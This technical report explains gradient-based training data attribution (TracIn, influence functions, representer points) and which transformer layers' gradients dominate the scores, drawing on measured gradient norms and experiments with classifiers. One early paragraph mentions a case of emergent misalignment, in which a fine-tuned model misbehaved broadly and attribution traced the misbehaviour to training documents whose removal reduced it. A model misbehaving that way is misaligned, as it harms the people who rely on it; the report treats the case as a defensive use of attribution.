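# Which Layers' Gradients to Use in Training Data Attribution

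## What gradient-similarity attribution computes

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior on a chosen test example. Suppose a language model completes the sentence "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to illustrate the problem, since dozens of differently worded articles may state it among many statements about where other people were born. An attribution method scores every training document for its contribution to this answer. If the method works, the articles on Curie's birthplace score highest, and a model trained without them would no longer give the answer.

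Attribution can be used to find mislabeled training data as well as to explain outputs. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Pruthi, Liu and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabeled image tends to rank high because it is an outlier, so the model has to learn its label mostly from the image itself. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images.

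Attribution is also used to select training data. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) scores a pool of instruction-and-answer examples against a target task and fine-tunes on the top 5%. Attribution can also help with safety problems. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data starts to misbehave much more widely. Researchers traced the misbehavior to particular training documents, and removing those documents reduced it at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

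The direct way to get such scores is to retrain the model once for every training example, leaving that example out, but this takes too much compute for a large model. Some methods instead use word overlap or the similarity of the model's internal representations. The methods in this report compare gradients.

### Loss, gradients and checkpoints

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. For one token, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

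The per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to all the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from the parameters.

A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's parameters, saved during training. The same example has a different gradient at each checkpoint because the parameters have changed.

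### The layers of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, whose parameters are arranged in layers that process the text one after another. The first is the word embedding layer, a table with one vector (a row of numbers) per token in the vocabulary. The rest of the stack is mainly a series of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which attention has four weight matrices and the feed-forward part has two. These blocks are the middle layers, although some studies treat the earliest and latest blocks separately.

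The last layer is also a matrix. In a text generator, it turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so it is as large as the word embedding table. In a classifier, it is the classification head, a much smaller matrix that produces one score per class.

The share of a model's parameters in the two vocabulary-sized matrices depends heavily on the model's size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) reports that they hold over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of language models, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Some models save space by using a single matrix for both input and output, a design called tied embeddings. Qwen3 models use tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters, but not at 8 billion. In a tied model, the first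 and last layers are the same weights, and their gradient is the sum of the gradients from the input and output uses.

### From one training step to a score

Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, the best-known gradient-similarity method. It starts from an ideal quantity, the total fall in the loss on a test example z′ over all the training steps taken on example z. If each step uses a single example, the totals for all training examples add up exactly to the drop in the loss on z′ between the start and end of training.

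Computing this exactly would mean having the test example in hand during training, so TracIn approximates it. Write w for the parameters, η for the learning rate, ℓ(w, z) for the loss on z and ∇ℓ(w, z) for its gradient. A step of gradient descent on z is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

If the step is small, the test loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ℓ(wₜ, z′) + ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

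Putting the first line into the second gives

ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The left side is the fall in test loss. The right side is the learning rate η times the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. The approximation error is of order η². Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

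That still requires the parameters at every step. The practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints w₁, w₂, … instead:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

This treats each training example as if training visited it once between checkpoints, with a constant learning rate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls that assumption unrealistic. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, in which case TracIn credits each member of a batch of size b with a 1/b share. Training also often uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient before each step. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the score predicts what retraining would do.

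A positive score means that the training example lowers the test loss. Pruthi and colleagues call such an example a proponent of the test example, and one with a negative score an opponent. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, print the TracIn formula with a minus sign, which would swap the two labels if taken literally. But they also call examples with positive scores proponents and expect the model's confidence in the right answer to drop when those examples are removed, so their results follow the usual convention.

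An older approach, the influence function, starts from a different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the test loss would change if one training example counted slightly more and the model settled into its new optimum. With the sign set so that positive means helpful, the answer is

IF(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(w, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse shrinks directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because the other training examples resist movement there, and it enlarges directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Two examples that share only what most of the data set shares therefore lose score relative to two that share something unusual.

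Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because they measure the change in loss from adding weight to an example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) notes this difference and treats gradient similarity as the special case in which H is the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. That assumption is crude, but with p parameters the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, so every usable version of H⁻¹ for a large model is an approximation.

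### A sum over layers

Now cut each gradient into pieces, one per layer, and write gₗ(z) for the piece that belongs to layer l. A dot product only multiplies matching coordinates and adds, so it makes no difference whether the adding happens all at once or layer by layer:

g(z) · g(z′) = Σₗ gₗ(z) · gₗ(z′)

This is exact. The dot product over all parameters is the sum of the layers' dot products, and leaving a layer out sets its term to zero. Choosing layers is therefore a matter of choosing weights cₗ in

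score(z, z′) = Σₗ cₗ gₗ(z) · gₗ(z′)

The plain dot product sets every cₗ to 1. A last-layer method sets cₗ to 1 for the last layer and 0 for all others. The weights can also take other values. For example, dividing each layer's term by a measure of its typical size is the same as setting cₗ to the reciprocal of that measure.

The choice of layers can turn a proponent into an opponent. For example, if the word embedding layer contributes +0.3 to the score for a pair of examples, the middle layers together −0.5, and the last layer +2.0, the full score is +1.8 and the training example is a proponent. Without the last layer, the score is −0.2 and the training example is a weak opponent. Weighting all layers equally can still favor one layer, because gradients differ in size from layer to layer and the layer with the largest gradients can dominate the total.

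For influence functions, the split by layer is only approximate, because the full inverse Hessian has entries that link parameters in different layers, and these add cross terms. Yu and colleagues note that recent methods drop the cross terms by giving each layer its own Hessian. The score is then again a sum with one term per layer, so the same question arises of which layers to include.

### Why anyone leaves layers out

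The first reason is memory. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each per-example gradient has 7 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, that is 14 gigabytes for one training example, and *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for 10,000 examples at roughly 140 terabytes. TracIn needs that much storage for each checkpoint. Computing the gradients also requires a separate forward and backward pass for every training example.

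Dropping layers is one way to reduce storage and computation. Another is random projection, which Pruthi and colleagues used. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, while keeping dot products correct on average. This keeps every layer in the score but adds some noise, and it reduces storage more than computation.

Many studies reduce the size of the gradients by using LoRA, the fine-tuning method of Hu and colleagues, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of small low-rank matrices alongside each weight matrix it adapts. Gradients then cover only the small matrices, which makes them orders of magnitude smaller, as Quirke and colleagues note. Using LoRA also determines which layers the gradients cover. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights in their experiments, and a gradient taken from such a model has no term for the word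 embedding layer, the feed-forward parts or the last layer. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compare attribution methods only on LoRA-tuned models and warn that their findings may not carry over to other sets of parameters.

Using fewer layers can improve the scores as well as save memory. Gu and colleagues found that small changes to the wording or formatting of the target examples, without changes to their content, altered which training examples were selected using gradients from all layers. Selections based on a single well-chosen layer were more stable. If some layers mostly reflect surface form, including their terms in the sum adds noise, however much memory is available.

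Researchers have given four main answers to which layers to use. Pruthi and colleagues used the last layer in most of their experiments, and Ran and colleagues defend that choice for today's language models, arguing that gradients are largest there. Yeh and colleagues argue for the word embedding layer. They find that later layers have large gradients that mostly cancel out over training, and that removing the examples ranked highest using the embedding layer changes predictions far more than removing those ranked highest using later layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, reject that argument and favor the middle layers, after testing how well each layer's gradients identify harmful training examples in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Methods such as TRAK and LoGra use all the layers and rescale the gradients by an estimate of curvature, so that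 a layer doesn't dominate the score merely because its gradients are large.

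## How much each layer contributes to an unnormalized dot product

In a plain dot product, one layer's term can be hundreds of times larger than another's. A term's size depends on the lengths of the two examples' gradients in that layer and on how closely their directions match. For most of a transformer's weights, one short formula gives both the lengths and the alignment.

### The gradient of one linear layer

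A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to output y = Wa. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backward from the loss through the layers. At this layer it produces the backpropagated error d, a vector containing the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of y.

The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by carrying input j to output i, so its derivative is dᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the whole matrix is therefore the outer product of d and a:

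G = d aᵀ

Squaring all the entries and adding them up gives ‖d‖²‖a‖², so the norm of the gradient (its length) is a product of two norms:

‖G‖ = ‖d‖ ‖a‖

The dot product with a second example, which has input a′ and error d′, factors in the same way:

G · G′ = (a · a′)(d · d′)

For example, let a = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1), so the entries of G are 3, 6, −1 and −2. Let a′ = (2, 0) and d′ = (1, 1), so the entries of G′ are 2, 0, 2 and 0. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 6 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 4. The short way gives the same result, (a · a′)(d · d′) = 2 × 2 = 4.

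Two examples get a large positive term from a layer only if the layer receives similar inputs from both and the loss gradients at its output are also similar. Similar inputs with opposite output gradients give a negative term. If the inputs are orthogonal, the term is zero, however large the output gradients are.

The factoring also saves computation and storage. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which divides credit for a model's performance among its training examples, uses the factoring to get the dot products for a whole batch from a single backward pass, without forming any per-example gradient. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) does the same layer by layer. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, G has 16.8 million entries, while a and d for one token have 8,192 together. Every token has its own a and d, so the saving in storage shrinks as texts get longer,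 and at 2,048 tokens the vectors take up as much room as the matrix.

The formula applies to both vocabulary-sized matrices. Looking up a token in the word embedding table is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. This input always has length 1, so the gradient is as long as the error. In the last layer of a text generator, a is the final vector at a position, and Ran and colleagues show that d is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1, d has length 0.14. If those probabilities are swapped, d has length 1.27, so for the same a, the badly predicted token has a last-layer gradient nine times as long.

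### Sums over tokens

A transformer applies the same matrix at every position in a text, so the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens (divided by their number, if the loss is an average):

G = Σₜ dₜ aₜᵀ

The dot product between two texts then pairs every position in one with every position in the other:

G · G′ = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(dₜ · d′ₛ)

Two texts of 1,000 tokens each give a million such terms per matrix. The norm of G is no longer a simple product either, because the tokens' gradients can reinforce or cancel each other. The sum of 1,000 token gradients of equal length is 1,000 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long if they are all perpendicular to each other. Two layers with equally large gradients on single tokens can therefore have gradients of very different sizes on whole texts.

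Some positions also count for much more than others. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, which is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) compared gradients by token position in several models, averaging over layers, and found that the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. This doesn't show how much of a weight matrix's gradient comes from the first token, because that also depends on the size of a. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. Texts that open with the same start marker therefore have the same a there, so their gradients at that position can differ only through their errors.

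### A worked example of domination

Suppose a model has three layers. A query and two training texts, A and B, each have a gradient norm of 1 in the embedding layer, 1 in the middle layer and 20 in the last layer. Text A's gradient strongly resembles the query's in the first two layers and hardly at all in the last. Text B's gradient resembles the query's only in the last layer, and only slightly.

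| | Norm | Cosine, A | Term, A | Cosine, B | Term, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle layer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Last layer | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.10 | 40 |
| Raw dot product | | | 21.2 | | 40 |
| Whole-gradient cosine | | | 0.053 | | 0.100 |
| Mean per-layer cosine | | | 0.417 | | 0.033 |

Each term is the layer's cosine times the product of the two norms. A layer with 20 times the norm therefore gets 400 times the weight, and B has the higher raw score. With these cosines, B already overtakes A once the last layer's norm passes 4.9. Vitel and Chhabra call this effect dominance: a few large scores outweigh the others when a method combines scores across layers.

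It may seem that cosine similarity would solve the problem, but taking it over the whole gradient does not. Each of the three gradients has a total length of √402, or about 20, so the cosine divides both raw scores by 402 and leaves their order unchanged. More generally, the whole-gradient cosine is a weighted sum of the layers' cosines:

cos(g, g′) = Σₗ (‖gₗ‖ ‖g′ₗ‖ / ‖g‖ ‖g′‖) cos(gₗ, g′ₗ)

Here the last layer's weight is 400/402, or 99.5%. Dividing by the gradient's total length removes the advantage of a text whose gradient is large in every layer, but a layer whose gradient is large for every text still gets most of the weight. Averaging the cosines computed separately in each layer does change the order and puts A far ahead.

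B may still be the right answer, because TracIn's derivation implies that one small step of plain gradient descent on B would lower the query's loss nearly twice as much as the same step on A. Any argument against the raw ranking therefore has to consider the whole training run. For instance, later steps may undo the change to the last layer. Adam also would not move the last layer 20 times as far, because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

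### Measured norms in the blocks

Most of the evidence on how closely real models resemble this example comes from engineers trying to keep training stable, not from attribution research.

Much of that work concerns layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to a running vector that is passed from block to block. The original design, Post-LN, normalizes the running vector after each addition, whereas Pre-LN normalizes only the copy that each part reads. Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, derived that Post-LN gradients are large in the blocks near the output and tend to shrink toward the input, while Pre-LN gradients stay about the same size across blocks. According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), the Post-LN result holds at initialization,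 before training.

*B2T Connection* (2022) found the same contrast in 18-layer translation-style transformers, where the gradients of the lower layers vanished under Post-LN but not under Pre-LN. Pre-LN avoids the problem because the error can travel back through the residual additions without passing through a normalization. *NormFormer* (2021) reports the opposite imbalance under Pre-LN, with larger gradients in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

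*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes Pre-LN as the current standard, so the steep Post-LN pattern should apply to few recent language models. But the design is still changing, and *Peri-LN* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize the output of each part. Measurements on trained models also don't all agree with the theory. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025), a study of optimizers, plots gradient norms in a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They are smaller in the embedding layer and early blocks than in the later blocks, even though LLaMA uses Pre-LN. So the position of a model's normalization isn't enough to predict which blocks will have the largest gradients after training.

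### Measured norms in the embedding and output matrices

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known report of a dominant embedding layer. It describes the training of a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters. Early in training, the embedding layer's gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than that of other layers and fluctuated wildly. Spikes in the gradient norm came a few steps before training collapsed. Multiplying the embedding gradient by 0.1 removed most of the spikes.

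This is strong evidence about one unusual model. GLM-130B uses a variant of Post-LN and 16-bit arithmetic with a narrow range, and it learned by filling in blanks, not only by predicting the next token. The finding is also about early training, whereas attribution usually uses a finished model or checkpoints from across the run.

Spikes, which are sudden jumps in an individual parameter's gradient, are also different from large norms. *SPAM* (2025) counted spikes over 1,000 training steps of a LLaMA model with 60 million parameters. The embedding layer had about 12 million and the output matrix had 13,893, though both have 16.4 million parameters. Rare tokens may explain part of the difference. Their rows in the embedding table get no gradient in most batches, so an ordinary gradient can look like a jump.

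More recent reports attribute the largest gradient to the output matrix. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that the output matrix's gradient in their model, which has 1.9 billion parameters and 36 blocks, is an order of magnitude larger than that of any other layer. They don't give norms for each layer, but if "layer" here means a block, the output matrix would hold over 70% of the squared gradient norm. They also describe the remedy in GLM-130B as scaling the output layer's gradient, while Zeng and colleagues describe it as scaling the embedding layer's gradient. Both descriptions would be right if GLM-130B has tied embeddings, and the spikes could then come from the shared matrix's use at either the input or the output.

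Of these studies, only the one by Ran and colleagues measured layers for attribution. They computed each layer's share of the squared gradient norm on web text, for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 to 32 billion. The share peaked sharply at the output matrix in both families. In the largest OLMo model, the matrix's squared gradient norm was 27.8 times that of the average block. Fine-tuning on three tasks barely changed how the shares were distributed across layers, so the peak isn't limited to early training.

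The ratio of 27.8 compares the squared norm of the output matrix with that of a single block. In a model with 64 blocks, the blocks together have more than twice the squared norm of the output matrix, whose share of the total is about 30%. This matches the roughly 0.3 that Ran and colleagues give for typical large models. If the middle layer of the worked example were replaced by 64 blocks with norm 1 and the last layer had a squared norm of 27.8, text A would score about 40 and text B about 2.8. The output matrix would not determine the ranking, even though it would be the largest single contributor.

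Ran and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the peak. They derive a lower bound on the ratio between the output matrix and the average block:

ratio ≥ (C_h / C_x) · L(1 − κ²) / (‖W‖²(1 − κ²ᴸ))

L is the number of blocks, and κ is a factor below 1 by which the error shrinks as it passes back through each block. ‖W‖ is the most that the output matrix can stretch a vector, and C_h and C_x are bounds on the squared lengths of the final vector and the vectors inside the model. The bound grows with depth only because κ is below 1. As κ approaches 1, L cancels out and the growth disappears. Yet the analysis by Xiong and colleagues suggests that errors keep their size in Pre-LN models, and *NormFormer* found gradients that grow toward the input. Even with κ well below 1, the bound doesn't imply that the output matrix dominates more in deeper models. Extra blocks far from the output would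 have almost no gradient, so they would lower the average without changing the total much. The measured peak is better evidence than the derivation.

Another possible explanation is that only the output matrix receives the full error, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Every earlier layer receives only what passes back through that matrix, a vector with far fewer entries. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that 95–99% of the error's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 lies in directions that the matrix cannot pass back. The figure hardly changed over the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports over 99% for a model with 135 million parameters.

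These percentages overstate the loss, because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original. If the lost part has 95% of the original length, the surviving part has 31%, and if the lost part has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. This agrees with the cosines of about 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi report between the full error and the surviving part. Multiplying the surviving error by the output matrix also changes its length. So the bottleneck may help explain why the output matrix has such a large gradient, but it doesn't determine the size of the gradients in the blocks.

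| Study | Purpose | Model | Quantity | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Training stability | Untrained transformers | Expected norm by block | Late blocks in Post-LN, about equal in Pre-LN |
| Zeng and colleagues | Training stability | GLM-130B, early training | Norm | Embedding layer |
| *SPAM* | Training stability | LLaMA, 60 million parameters | Number of spikes | Embedding layer |
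| *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* | Optimizer design | LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | Norm | Late blocks |
| Li and colleagues | Training stability | Index-1.9B | Norm, stated without figures by layer | Output matrix |
| Ran and colleagues | Attribution | Pythia and OLMo | Share of squared norm | Output matrix |

### Large gradients and important components

Letting large gradients dominate the dot product might be reasonable if they marked the parts of a model that matter most. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tests whether they do, using very small transformers with four layers of four attention heads each, trained to reverse or sort lists of integers. It is an interpretability study, so it measures the importance of model components rather than training examples.

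Ye ranked the 20 components in each model (16 attention heads and four feed-forward parts) both by gradient norm, adjusted for the number of parameters, and by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was fixed at its average value. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 on reversal. On sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten training runs and was −0.18 in one run.

On the sorting task, the mean gradient norms of the attention heads in layers one to four were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052, so the last layer's norm was less than a third of the second's. But the last layer had the most heads with small gradients and large effects on accuracy, and the second layer had the most heads with large gradients and little effect.

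On sorting, removing the second group's high-gradient components one at a time lowered accuracy by about 3 points each, but removing them together lowered it by 44. These components compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time understates their importance. The result still shows that gradient norm is a poor guide to what a single component does. The models are tiny, and because only attention heads were measured, the norms don't show whether the embedding or output matrix dominates. Ye also didn't test whether the gradients of the important layers are better at finding influential training examples.

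### Parameter count, gradient size and agreement

Claims that a layer dominates the dot product often conflate its parameter count, the size of its gradients, and how closely those gradients align across examples.

A layer with more parameters adds more terms to the dot product, but those terms can be tiny. In one small news classifier that Yeh and colleagues trained, 102 bias parameters had a larger total gradient norm than all the weights. The output matrix also has a large gradient for its size, though the disproportion is milder. It holds less than 5% of the parameters in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but in large models it typically accounts for about 30% of the squared gradient norm.

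Agreement means that different examples' gradients point in similar directions. In the same classifier, a convolutional network rather than a transformer, Yeh and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of test examples in four layers. From the first layer (the embedding layer) to the last, the averages were 0.035, 0.075, 0.21 and 0.23. Even if gradients had the same length in all four layers, the last layer's average term would be more than six times the embedding layer's.

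The gradient norms that engineers monitor during training come from the average gradient of a batch, so they depend on both the lengths of the individual gradients and how much their directions agree. If n examples have gradients of equal length in a layer and an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their average is c + (1 − c)/n times that of a single gradient. With 1,000 examples and the cosines above, the batch gradient would be about 2.5 times as long in the last layer as in the embedding layer, even if the individual gradients were equally long in both. The norms in stability studies are therefore weak evidence about per-example gradients. Ran and colleagues treat one token at a time in their theoretical analysis and describe their measurements as per token too. This avoids the averaging but doesn't show how the token gradients add up over a whole text.

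If the last layer's gradients had a cosine of 0.23 for every candidate, and all the gradients were equally long, the layer would add the same amount to every score and wouldn't affect the ranking. To control the ranking, a layer needs large gradients and cosines that differ between candidates. In the worked example, a cosine difference of 0.05 was enough because the layer's weight was 400. Ran and colleagues make the related point that a layer isn't necessarily useful for retrieval just because the gradient is concentrated there.

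No published study appears to have measured, across many queries to a current language model, how much each layer's term in the dot product varies between candidate texts. Existing norm measurements show that the output matrix often has the largest gradient of any single layer, but not that it usually determines which training examples rank highest.

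## The case for the last layer

For years, researchers usually computed gradient-based attribution scores for large networks from the last layer alone, often without stating this choice, as Yeh and colleagues (2022) note. It was a reasonable choice because the last layer's gradient takes little compute and is small in a classifier, and because the theory behind influence functions holds for that layer without the assumptions that deep networks violate.

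### Cost and convexity

We can compute the last layer's gradient without backpropagating through other layers. The forward pass gives the layer's input a, and we can calculate the error d from the predicted probabilities and the label.

In the small news classifier that Yeh and colleagues trained, the last layer has 440 parameters and the word embedding layer has 3.2 million. Once the gradients were computed, scoring one pair of training and test examples took 8 microseconds with the last layer and 400 microseconds with the embedding layer. The gap between layers is much wider for influence functions, which need an inverse Hessian. Scoring a pair with them took 20 microseconds on the last layer and 0.1 seconds on the second layer, even though the second layer has only 6,400 parameters.

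The theoretical advantage of the last layer is convexity. If every layer below it is frozen, its inputs are fixed, and training it is logistic regression. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights makes the loss strictly convex, which means it curves upward in every direction and so has at most one minimum. The loss of a whole network is not convex in its weights.

Koh and Liang assume this setting when they derive the influence function. In their tests with logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes after removing an example and retraining. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, they had to add a damping term to the Hessian, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

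However, the guarantee covers only what would happen if someone removed an example and refitted the last layer on the same activations. Retraining the whole network would change the activations too, and a last-layer score leaves that effect out.

### Activation similarity times error agreement

A classifier's last layer turns the final activation vector a into one score per class, f = Wa, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. If the correct class is y, the loss is

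ℓ = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to f_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class, so the error d has the same form as in a text generator. The factoring rule for linear layers then gives, at a single checkpoint,

last-layer score = (a · a′)(d · d′)

The first factor is the similarity of the two final activations, and the second is the agreement of the two prediction errors.

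With two classes, the second factor, d · d′, is 2qq′ if the two examples have the same label and −2qq′ if they don't, where q and q′ are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong class for the training and test examples. Suppose the test example has q′ = 0.1. A well-learned training example with the same label, q = 0.05 and an activation similarity of 0.9 scores 0.009. A misclassified one with q = 0.95 and a similarity of only 0.3 scores 0.057, more than six times as much. Because q depends only on the training example, the misclassified example's high q scales up its score by the same factor for every test example.

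The sign can be just as uninformative. Many networks end in activations that are never negative, so a · a′ is never negative either. In a two-class problem, this means that no training example with the test example's label can be an opponent, and no example with the other label can be a proponent. Koh and Liang showed that this is wrong for logistic regression on pixel values, which are also non-negative, because many training images of the correct class raised the test loss. Their influence function replaces a · a′ with aᵀH⁻¹a′, which can be negative even when all the activations are positive. With three or more classes, two examples with different labels can be proponents of each other under the plain score if the model mistakes both for the same third class.

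### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, arrived at the same activation similarity by another route. Suppose the training loss includes a penalty λ‖W‖² on the last layer, and training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. With n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ dᵢaᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W shows that the last layer is a weighted sum of the training activations. Multiplying it by the test activation a′ gives the test example's class scores:

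Wa′ = Σᵢ αᵢ (aᵢ · a′), where αᵢ = −dᵢ / (2λn)

Each term is one training example's contribution, called its representer value, and the terms add up exactly to the model's output. A training example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of the others. This effect is strongest when the model fits the training example badly and the example's activation is similar to the test example's.

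Unlike the last-layer TracIn score, this one has no factor for the test example's error, because it explains the class scores rather than the loss. It also needs a stationary point, which ordinary training rarely reaches. Yeh and colleagues (2018) therefore refit the last layer, if necessary by training it to reproduce the original model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the refit took about 7 seconds, and comparing one test image with the whole training set then took 0.1 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds for the same comparison. Pruthi and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, so its explanations may not be faithful to the original.

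The method did produce some useful explanations. One animal classifier mistook 12 test images of antelopes for deer, and the same four training images were among the strongest negative contributors for all 12. Each of the four showed an antelope and another animal, and was labeled as the other animal.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, lists the dependence of representer points on only the final layer's representation as a drawback, and says that influence functions use the entire model. In experiments of the time, the difference was often smaller. For example, when Yeh and colleagues compared the two methods on animal photographs, they computed influence functions on the last layer too.

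### How it became the default

Koh and Liang applied influence functions to Inception v3, a large image classifier, with all but the top layer frozen. They noted that freezing layers this way was common in computer vision and made the problem equivalent to logistic regression. They used all the parameters only in a small convolutional network, which had 2,616.

To save computation, Pruthi and colleagues used the last layer's gradients for CIFAR-10, for ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) and for sorting Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories. Their digit classifier was small enough for them to use all 240,000 parameters. They list choosing layers among the approximations that make TracIn scalable, and say that the choice takes human judgment.

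On CIFAR-10, influence functions and representer points each found fewer than half of the mislabeled images in the first fifth of their rankings, far fewer than TracIn did. But all three methods used the last layer, so the result provides no evidence about which layer is best. Neither of these studies was designed to compare layers, and the last layer was the default because it was convenient.

### Evidence from toxic comments

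In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues (2022) examined what last-layer TracIn retrieves. They had fine-tuned BERT, a text transformer, on 50,000 online comments to label them as toxic or non-toxic. They ranked these training comments by the full last-layer score, by the loss term alone and by activation similarity alone. On average, the top 100 by the full score shared 49 comments with the top 100 by the loss term and 22 with the top 100 by similarity. Two random sets of 100 would share 0.2 comments on average, so both factors matter, but the loss term matters more.

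They also checked where the top proponent of one test comment ranked for 40 randomly chosen test comments. It was among the top 20 proponents or the top 20 opponents for 39 of them. This training comment is a sarcastic attack on another user but is labeled non-toxic, so the model may well have misclassified it. The antelope photographs show that a shared result isn't always a mistake, but those 12 test images all had the same error. It is hard to see how one insult could explain how the model classified nearly every comment.

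Pruthi and colleagues had already run into this problem. They removed misclassified training examples from their lists for Wikipedia and ImageNet because such examples have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples.

However, a badly fitted example tends to have large gradients in every layer, since backpropagation computes them all from the same error. The overlap counts therefore don't show that the last layer is worse than the others. A second experiment tests the activation similarity more directly. Yeh and colleagues kept the error term and replaced a · a′ with TF-IDF similarity, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. They then removed the top 10 to 100 proponents, retrained, and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct label fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

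| Task and model | Activation similarity | TF-IDF similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| News topics, BERT | 0.021 | 0.090 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | −0.006 | 0.004 |

For the first two tasks, counting shared words worked four to five times better than comparing a trained network's activations, probably because a classifier's final activations only have to separate the classes and can discard most of what distinguishes one toxic comment from another. In the last two rows, the differences are well within the noise. Word overlap is a poor guide in the sentence-pair task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, because a single "not" can reverse the answer. (RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and the sentence-pair test removed up to 5,000 examples.)

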